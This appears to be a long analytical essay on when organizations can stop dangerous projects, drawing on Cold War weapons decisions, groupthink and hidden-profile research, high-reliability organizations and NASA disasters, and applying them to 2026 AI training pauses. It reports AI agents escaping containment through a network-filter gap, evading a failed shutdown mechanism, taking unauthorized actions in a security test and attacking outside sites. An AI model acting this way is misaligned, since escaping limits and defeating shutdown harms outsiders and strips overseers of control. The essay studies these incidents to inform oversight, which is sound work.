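Soviet leaders found their biological weapons program hard to stop. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that in 1990 he drafted an order for Mikhail Gorbachev's government that would end offensive work. He said his superior added a paragraph telling the laboratories to stay ready to resume production.

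President Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb met open opposition. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. In October the commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against it. Six of the eight advisers present thought the United States should never build such a weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The commission itself voted three to two against the effort.

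The Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress favored building the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked three senior officials for advice and met them on January 31, 1950. He asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The meeting took about seven minutes, after four months of debate. American scientists tested their first full hydrogen device in November 1952.

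If the commission had held a veto, the all-out effort could not have begun that January, but if the Joint Chiefs had held one in 1969, the biological weapons program would have continued. In both cases, a veto would have kept the existing policy in place, whether or not it was safe. American restraint probably would not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb, either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

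### Restraint without a single commander

Nixon gave up biological weapons, but he fought to keep the American supersonic airliner and lost. President Kennedy had launched the project in 1963, with the government paying most of the cost of the prototypes, which Boeing was to build. Opponents objected to the expense, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Nixon continued to support the project even though a committee he appointed in 1969 was largely negative about it and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led another review for the White House, testified against it in Congress.

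In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. The House narrowly voted to revive the project in May, but the Senate refused, and the funding stayed cut.

Congress took eight years to stop the airliner. It did not command the project, but it could stop it because the work needed new money every year. Nixon needed the consent of both chambers to proceed, so opponents could block him with a majority in either one. Many economists also expected the airliner to lose money, which made it easier to give up than a profitable product would have been.

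The moratorium on recombinant DNA research depended even less on authority. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 warned about the risks. A year later, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumor viruses. The committee had no power to enforce this request.

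About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow the moratorium. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the request for it but now wanted to lift it. Another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, feared that guidelines would become rigid law. The organizers wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone supported it the next morning. It allowed most work to resume with precautions that matched the risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, but postponed the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, so compliance then depended partly on an agency that could withhold money.

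### The statement and pauses of 2026

The AI companies' pauses followed an appeal from their own staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The number of signatures later rose to 1,386. Company leaders supported the appeal. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

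The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down later, because each company was under intense pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask any company to stop immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, two companies briefly halted some of their work. Some people in the industry credited the statement for these pauses, but the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents would have been reason enough.

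OpenAI had begun to stop some of its work in July. It said on August 18 that, right after the attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then decided whether each kind of work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold on August 18.

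OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent. OpenAI wrote only that "we" had made these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell from its statement who proposed the pause or who objected.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. But about two weeks later, Nolan reported that Anthropic had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a British government security test.

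OpenAI's second halt was shorter but broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot, and a shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run first. It then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI later reported that the halt ended on October 1, after 11 days.

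This escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its improved defenses. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier improvements were insufficient. If so, OpenAI did pause the first time but resumed some work before solving the problem. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as AI develops. President Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but OpenAI did not need the government's permission to stop.

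### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

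Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. One hundred people would provide about 600 person-weeks of work during the six-week delay alone. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests.

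The delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate of 2 to 3 days and says it is probably slightly too low. The main reason for the difference is that other research continues. Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Both claims can be true, because a model can arrive weeks late while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities loses only days. Neither figure measures how much safer the extra work will make the next model.

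Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI increasingly automated its own development, the delay would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

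Critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near a cliff. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to let work among its staff might be able to settle the question.

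### Ability and willingness to stop

The 2026 pauses are better evidence that a company can stop its models than that it is willing to. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its strongest models for 11 days, although one of its shutdown mechanisms had just failed. It has since built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Rivals could not be sure from outside that every machine was idle, but OpenAI at least had enough control to attempt a full halt.

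Willingness to pause is harder to judge, because none of these pauses clearly required a company to give up its competitive position. The known pauses lasted between 11 days and several weeks. OpenAI stopped after its models had attacked outsiders or escaped their limits, and after signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Continuing would have risked more attacks and a worse scandal, so self-interest may explain much of its caution. OpenAI said its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

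Anthropic's delay is somewhat stronger evidence of willingness, since no incident forced it. But Anthropic chose its length and can end it. Investors did not visibly punish the company, whose shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. The rise does not prove that they liked the delay, because rumors of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating. Anthropic's ability to pause also does not mean it will promise to do so. In February it had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls.

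The older cases suggest that central authority mainly carries out what the leader wants. Within two years, Nixon used the same office to end the biological weapons program and to try to save the airliner. South African presidents built nuclear bombs and dismantled them when circumstances changed. Truman could have declined to pursue the hydrogen bomb but decided to go ahead. Advice can still change what a leader wants. The 1969 review helped Nixon see how little he would lose by giving up biological weapons, but Truman's advisers could not overcome his fear of falling behind the Soviet Union.

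A dominant AI actor would have less reason for that fear, and its leader might find restraint easier than Truman did. Yet leaders can fear rivals that don't exist. Many people in the Soviet biological weapons program believed that the United States was secretly continuing its own program, years after Nixon had ended it. A dominant actor that suspected a hidden competitor might behave the same way, and unified command would make it easier to hide the work from anyone who doubted the threat.

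### How the choice of cases biases the comparison

The four cases of central authority, two leaders who ended weapons programs and two governments that pushed them forward, were chosen because both outcomes are instructive, so they don't show how often central authority produces restraint. The two cases without a commander both ended in restraint, but they leave out every occasion when a legislature kept funding a dangerous project or scientists could not agree to stop.

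The technologies also differed in value. In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which many of his own officials considered nearly useless, while in 1950 Truman was deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb that might determine the balance of power. Either president might have made the other's choice in the other's position. Powerful AI would probably be more like the hydrogen bomb in strategic value, and it would also bring in money.

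Secrecy distorts the record too. The Soviet program is well known because insiders left and described it, and South Africa's because de Klerk chose to announce it. A central command that is good at hiding dangerous work will be missing from any list of failures. The AI companies announced and described their own pauses, but outsiders rarely hear about proposed pauses that the chief executive rejected.

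## How small deciding groups go wrong

Nixon and Truman made their decisions after hearing from a few advisers, and the head of an AI project would probably do the same. Advisers can correct a leader's mistakes only if they say what they know. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups of very able people often fail to do this. He called the failure *groupthink*.

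### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis uses the term for what happens when members of a cohesive group want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. In this theory, prior conditions produce symptoms of groupthink, which then produce defects in the decision.

The review *Groupthink Theory* lists three conditions that precede groupthink: cohesion, faults in how the group is organized, and a stressful situation, such as an outside threat or a recent failure. The organizational faults are isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes one option, lack of a methodical procedure, and members who are too alike.

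Janis lists eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, keep their own doubts to themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and other members. Such a group then tends to consider only two or three options, neglect its own organization's experts and make no contingency plans.

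### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. The plan assumed that old bombers could destroy Cuba's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. All three assumptions were wrong, and Janis found that none of President Kennedy's advisers had questioned the CIA about them.

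Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to the plan in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told Schlesinger at a party that the president had made up his mind and not to push any further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not tell the group that three other officials had strong objections. The president asked skeptical questions but let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once. At the most important meeting, he asked the members one by one for their votes but left out Schlesinger.

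In October 1962 Kennedy and much the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time he stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. The group brought in outside experts and split into subgroups, which wrote rival plans and criticized each other's. Many members at first favored an air strike, but Kennedy eventually chose a naval blockade. Janis concluded from the two cases that better procedures could prevent groupthink among the same people.

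The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the new procedures, because Kennedy had learned from the first failure to distrust confident military plans and might have done better in 1962 with the old procedures too. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, Esser (1998) describes Clark McCauley's argument that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group first agreed quickly that a tough military response was needed, which McCauley counts as groupthink, and only then considered carefully which response to choose. Executives could make the same mistake by carefully debating which safeguards to add to a training run without asking whether to continue it.

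Later disclosures also showed that the missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He decided this with a few advisers and kept it from most of the group. The wider debate helped produce the blockade, but only part of the bargain that ended the crisis.

### What the archives did to Janis's account

Janis wrote before most of the records on the Bay of Pigs were made public. Gleijeses (1995), in *Ships in the Night*, used newly declassified documents and interviews to argue that the CIA and the White House each wrongly assumed that the other shared its understanding of the plan. CIA planners expected Kennedy to send American forces if the invasion was about to fail, although he had ruled this out. White House officials believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas, but the final landing site was surrounded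 by swamp and far from any suitable mountains.

Some people who could have cleared this up never got the chance. In January 1961 Jack Hawkins, one of the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion, wrote a memorandum listing political decisions the operation needed. His colleague Jack Esterline agreed with it, and they sent it to Richard Bissell, who ran the operation. Bissell later said it did not go much further than his office. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence knew almost nothing about the plan.

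Other records and memoirs suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by how much they would hurt him politically. Eisenhower's administration had begun the operation, and canceling it would have made the new president look weak on Castro. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* instead blames Kennedy for dismantling Eisenhower's formal staff organization.

These explanations call for different remedies. If members hide their doubts to keep the group happy, a leader can invite criticism. Inviting criticism would not have corrected the misunderstanding about American forces, because neither side knew it existed. Having each side write down what it expected to happen if the landing failed might have exposed it. Neither remedy would help much when a leader understands the danger but goes ahead to avoid looking weak.

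### Groupthink under test

Janis developed his theory mostly from famous failures, and anyone who knows that a decision ended badly can easily find faults in how people made it. A study he wrote with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth avoided part of this problem by examining 19 international crises, whatever their outcome. Esser reports that the more defects the decision process had, the worse the result tended to be for American interests. This supports Janis's claim that a bad process leads to a bad result, but not his claim that the desire for agreement causes the bad process.

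Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, tested more of the chain. Coders read histories of ten decisions and rated each group on a standard set of descriptions. The researchers then compared the ratings with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision making. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his original cases, although the historians also knew how each decision had turned out. The groupthink pattern did not fit President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, which Janis had thought a likely example.

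In a statistical model of the ten cases, organizational and procedural faults were strongly linked to the search for agreement. A stressful situation had little or no effect, and neither did cohesion, which Janis had considered the most important condition. Ten cases are very few for a causal model, but Esser cites a combined analysis of nine laboratory experiments that found no overall relationship between how cohesive a group was and how well it decided.

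If this is right, a leadership team can be close and loyal without losing its judgment, which is encouraging for the hope that a dominant AI actor can be both coherent and careful.

Esser found only eleven laboratory tests of the theory. In one, by Matie Flowers, groups playing school administrators had to decide what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups were friends and others were strangers, and some leaders were trained to be directive. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but friendship made no difference. Three other experiments also found that a dominant leader narrowed the discussion, and a fifth had mixed results.

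Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, report that experiments on leadership style did not find worse final decisions. No study had confirmed groupthink theory's full chain from conditions to symptoms to defects in decision-making. Some researchers wanted to drop the theory and others wanted to repair it. The evidence seems strong enough to justify concern about domineering leaders and poor procedures, but not to predict that a particular group will fail.

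### When each member holds part of the answer

A group can also go wrong without any pressure to agree. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, 83 percent of groups chose A.

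In other groups, each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of its eight strengths. Different members knew different strengths, so together the group still had all the information. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because members can see which option is best only by combining what they know. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned the students that others might have information they lacked.

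Discussion did little to help. In one version, 25 percent of the students preferred A at the start, so about 26 percent of groups of four would contain at least two supporters of A by chance, and 24 percent of the groups chose A. Every group that chose the best candidate despite the divided information had begun with at least two supporters.

Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a group is more likely to discuss a fact if more of its members know it. Suppose five executives are discussing a training run. All of them know the same three reasons to continue: excellent test scores, waiting customers and a rival close behind. Each also knows one reason to stop that the others don't, such as a strange network connection or a failed safety test. If the reasons are equally strong, each executive has a better case for continuing, but together they know five reasons to stop and only three to continue.

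Suppose anyone who knows a reason has a 40 percent chance of mentioning it. A reason all five members know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent, but a reason only one member knows comes up 40 percent of the time. On average, the group hears 2.8 reasons to continue and 2 to stop. All five reasons to stop come up about 1 percent of the time.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members already had than of the information that only some had, a difference of about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports that these groups were also eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

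Experience and financial incentives do not seem to remove the bias toward shared information. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons) found it among senior business executives, and *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found it among physicians diagnosing cases in teams of three. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best option, but their groups still did worse than random guessing.

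Sharing all the facts may not help a group whose members have already formed a preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then the record of a discussion that included all the facts. The participants still hardly ever found the right answer, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of their earlier preference.

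Consulting a team of AI agents may not solve the problem. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden-profile tasks to groups of AI agents built on 15 different models. The groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents that had all the information. Larger groups did worse. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they rarely asked what the others knew. Simple communication rules helped considerably. Models have improved a lot since these tests, so current agents may do better.

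### Which remedies work

Janis recommended that at least one member of a group play *devil's advocate*, arguing against the majority whatever that member really thinks. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. A devil's advocate is easy to appoint, but everyone knows that the advocate is acting. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while listeners who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up more support for their existing view. These experiments mostly measured how people thought rather than whether they reached the right answer.

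A leader cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but can avoid choosing only people who agree. Stasser and Titus's results suggest that one doubter may not be enough. An executive team may take doubts about a run more seriously when two members really hold them than when only one does.

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more elaborate system, *multiple advocacy*, in which officials with different views argue before the president, who then decides. An aide makes sure each side has enough staff, information and access to argue well, and must not promote a policy of his own. George based the proposal on case studies from the history of American foreign policy rather than controlled tests. In an AI project, it might mean giving the people who want to stop a run as many engineers and computers to test their case as the people who want to continue.

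Leaders can also give their own opinion last. Esser describes an experiment by Carrie Leana in which groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader had stated early, although members privately agreed with it less. A leader who speaks first may therefore mistake obedience for support. There is only weak evidence that speaking last improves the final decision, but it takes almost no effort.

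For hidden profiles, the most useful step is probably to collect facts before anyone states a preference. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of a group's decision. Each executive could write down every warning from their own department, and all could read the full list before discussing what to do. The wording of the question may matter too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students who believed they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery did better than those who thought they could only make a judgment. Executives may therefore share more of what they know if they are asked "Has this model tried to deceive its testers?" than if they are asked "Are we comfortable going on?"

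### A few executives and one training run

McCauley found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promotes one option, and members who are too alike. The leaders of a secretive AI project could easily meet all three conditions. Security rules would keep most outsiders away. The chief executive might already have promised the next model to investors or ministers. Many of the executives would have trained at the same few laboratories, and so may share blind spots that no voting rule can correct.

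Shared stakes could make agreement more likely even among people who dislike each other. Bertram Raven's study of Watergate, which Esser summarizes, found that loyalty to Nixon and the wish to stay in the group held his advisers together, though they were not especially fond of one another. Executives whose shares and careers depend on the chief executive might behave similarly.

Time pressure is a less certain danger, since neither McCauley nor Tetlock and colleagues found that it predicted groupthink. But it may still do harm by ending a discussion before anyone raises the facts that only one member knows. The physicians in Larson and colleagues' experiment brought up such facts later than information they all had.

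Making people answer for their decisions might help small groups decide better. In an experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Those who expected to be held accountable, especially as individuals, took fewer risks and made better decisions. In a second experiment, similar effects appeared only among men.

### The price of more voices

Janis admitted that his remedies had drawbacks. Open criticism can prolong a debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, outside reviewers can leak, and a leader who dislikes the emerging consensus may end up in a power struggle with the group. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, Mintz and Wayne describe the opposite of groupthink, in which a group is too divided to decide well.

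President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan had some of these problems. It took about three months, and early on somebody leaked the commanding general's confidential assessment to the press. The general wanted roughly 40,000 more troops. Obama sent 30,000 and announced when they would start to leave, which critics saw as a compromise between rival camps. The leaders of an AI project could reach a similar compromise by slowing a dangerous training run that they should have stopped.

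Open debate does not always have these results. Kennedy's advisers argued for six days in October 1962 before he announced the blockade, and the secret largely held. But the Soviet missiles were coming closer to readiness all that time. An AI project can keep the equivalent danger from growing by suspending the run while its leaders talk, though a long debate then delays the project.

A dominant AI actor can also keep the deciding group fairly small while collecting information from many people. Tausczik and Huang tested online groups of 4 to 32 people on a hidden-profile task and found that members of medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

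None of these remedies requires giving the advisers a veto. Under multiple advocacy one person still decides, so the project can hear more objections and still act under a single command. But the leader can hear the objections and proceed anyway. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to tell the group why he opposed the invasion. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy moved on to the next item without asking what anyone thought.

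## Central command with error detection spread through the ranks

Senator Fulbright told Kennedy's advisers that the Bay of Pigs invasion was a mistake, but he had no power to delay it. On an American aircraft carrier, a sailor of the lowest rank can stop flight operations immediately, even though the captain has far more authority over the crew than a civilian manager has over employees. Some researchers call such ships *high-reliability organizations* because they do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. These organizations are probably the best evidence that unified command and internal checks can coexist.

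### Who can stop a flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes operations aboard two aircraft carriers under four captains. Much of the ship ran on constant formal orders and salutes, as the researchers had expected, but crews conducted flight operations almost as equals. A problem on deck can develop too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in the right circumstances even the most junior sailor there has a duty to suspend operations. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they do not punish sailors for false alarms, and they often publicly praise those who were right to stop. This makes sailors who have been wrong once less likely to be afraid to stop work again. Stopping also does little harm, because a pilot who cannot land usually flies around and tries again.

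Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing, in person and by telephone, with colleagues from many other units. Each resists demands that would make their own unit less safe, and a superior settles the matter by direct order only in the rare cases when they deadlock. Rochlin and colleagues think a stable hierarchy makes this informal cooperation possible, because officers gain little by undermining each other and all benefit if the ship does well. The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information.

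The crew detects errors by listening. Cables stretched across the deck catch each landing aircraft, and teams below deck set the cables' four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook off the aircraft, while one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as the teams report their settings. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the routine chatter but react almost instantly to anything unexpected.

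By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million engine settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings. These figures cover only one kind of error and rest partly on memory. The Navy also kept no record of near misses, in which somebody corrected a wrong setting in time.

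Aircraft carriers operate reliably even though half the officers leave each year and almost the entire crew changes about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues argue that this turnover does good as well as harm, because nearly everyone is always teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers keep questioning how things are done.

### Authority that follows knowledge

*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes similar shifts of authority in air traffic control. In quiet periods, controllers follow standard procedures under their supervisors. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather around the busiest screens to look for conflicts and suggest solutions, and skill counts for more than rank. In an emergency, everyone takes up rehearsed duties. Someone is always clearly responsible for each aircraft, so controllers can draw on many people's knowledge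 without giving pilots conflicting orders.

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) sets out five principles of high-reliability organizations. *Preoccupation with failure* means treating small errors as possible signs of a larger weakness. *Reluctance to simplify* means distrusting the first convenient explanation. *Sensitivity to operations* means leaders know what is happening on the front line, and *commitment to resilience* means they prepare to recover from errors that get through. *Deference to expertise* means the person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

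These principles are hard to follow. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* argues that the research oversimplifies the processes that undermine its advice, and *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) explain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that, under the theory, frontline workers are expected to invent new actions in a crisis and sometimes to get around foolish rules. This could be dangerous in an AI project. An engineer who breaks a rule to stop a training run usually just delays the project, but one who switches off a monitor because it keeps interrupting the run may remove the only protection. A project could therefore let staff improvise to stop work but not to continue it.

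Sailors' power to stop flight operations also did not extend to deciding whether the ship was ready for them. To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, at visibly higher risk. Rochlin and colleagues describe a "can-do" Navy that is reluctant to admit it is not ready until the danger is far advanced. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied subunits, which may not represent the whole organization. An AI company could similarly let any engineer stop a training run while nobody below the chief executive dared to question the release date.

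### Accidents that good organization may not prevent

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even a well-run organization cannot prevent every disaster with certain technologies. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back its emergency cooling. The plant lost coolant through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

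Perrow considered such accidents normal, meaning unavoidable, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one failure quickly causes another, leaving little time to work out what is happening. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, but tightly coupled systems need central control and prompt obedience to fixed procedures. Perrow concluded that no organization can fully provide both. La Porte and Consolini's study of controllers suggests that people can switch between the two ways of working, but they must first recognize what kind of trouble they are in, which the operators at Three Mile Island failed to do.

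Scott Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. If discipline, money and fear of disaster could prevent accidents, they should have done so there. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

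In another case, a safeguard created a danger. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its missile warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion there could have looked like the attack the bomber was supposed to help confirm. He also found that people often had reasons to play down such incidents, which made it harder to learn from them.

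Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses can support either theory. No nuclear weapon has ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, which may be due to luck or to strong defenses. The Wisconsin incident arguably involved both bad wiring and an alert officer who could act without waiting for orders.

They think Perrow and the optimists both made the mistake of classifying whole industries instead of examining particular systems. The optimists presented aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled systems that rarely fail. But designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled. They divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake in time. Carriers can delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, which is when the researchers visited.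 Loosely coupled systems are often less efficient, however.

The organizations in these studies also mostly faced hazards they understood. Leveson and colleagues note that the optimists listed stable technical processes among the hallmarks of reliability. A sailor who has seen hundreds of landings knows what a bad one looks like, but permission to stop an operation is less useful to someone watching an entirely new kind of system, who may not know what to look for.

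### How the right to object failed at NASA

Engineers who foresaw the danger to the space shuttle Challenger had a formal chance to object, and they used it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters might fail in the cold expected the next morning. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius). NASA officials challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately, during which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. The NASA officials with the final say had not heard about the engineers' warning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

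*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on one of OpenAI's safety policies, notes that Challenger's engineers could advise but had no veto. It proposes that risky steps should need the consent of four groups inside OpenAI, each of which could also halt work in an emergency. The engineers' employer, Thiokol, did have something close to a veto, because NASA wanted the company's written approval before launching. But Thiokol's managers controlled that approval, and they had a valuable contract with NASA to protect. A veto held by the engineers might have stopped the launch.

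Each joint in the shuttle's rocket boosters had a second O-ring in case the first failed. Leveson and colleagues explain that the backup convinced decision makers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch, although the same conditions could make both rings fail and the failure of one led to the failure of the other.

NASA changed its safety organization after Challenger. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers made several requests through different channels for images of the wing from military cameras or satellites. Managers saw no need for the images and did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email reminding colleagues of NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so", but never sent it. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

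The Columbia accident investigators found that engineers effectively had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. Without images of the shuttle, the engineers could not prove either. The right to speak was therefore of little use without the means to investigate and some power over what happened next.

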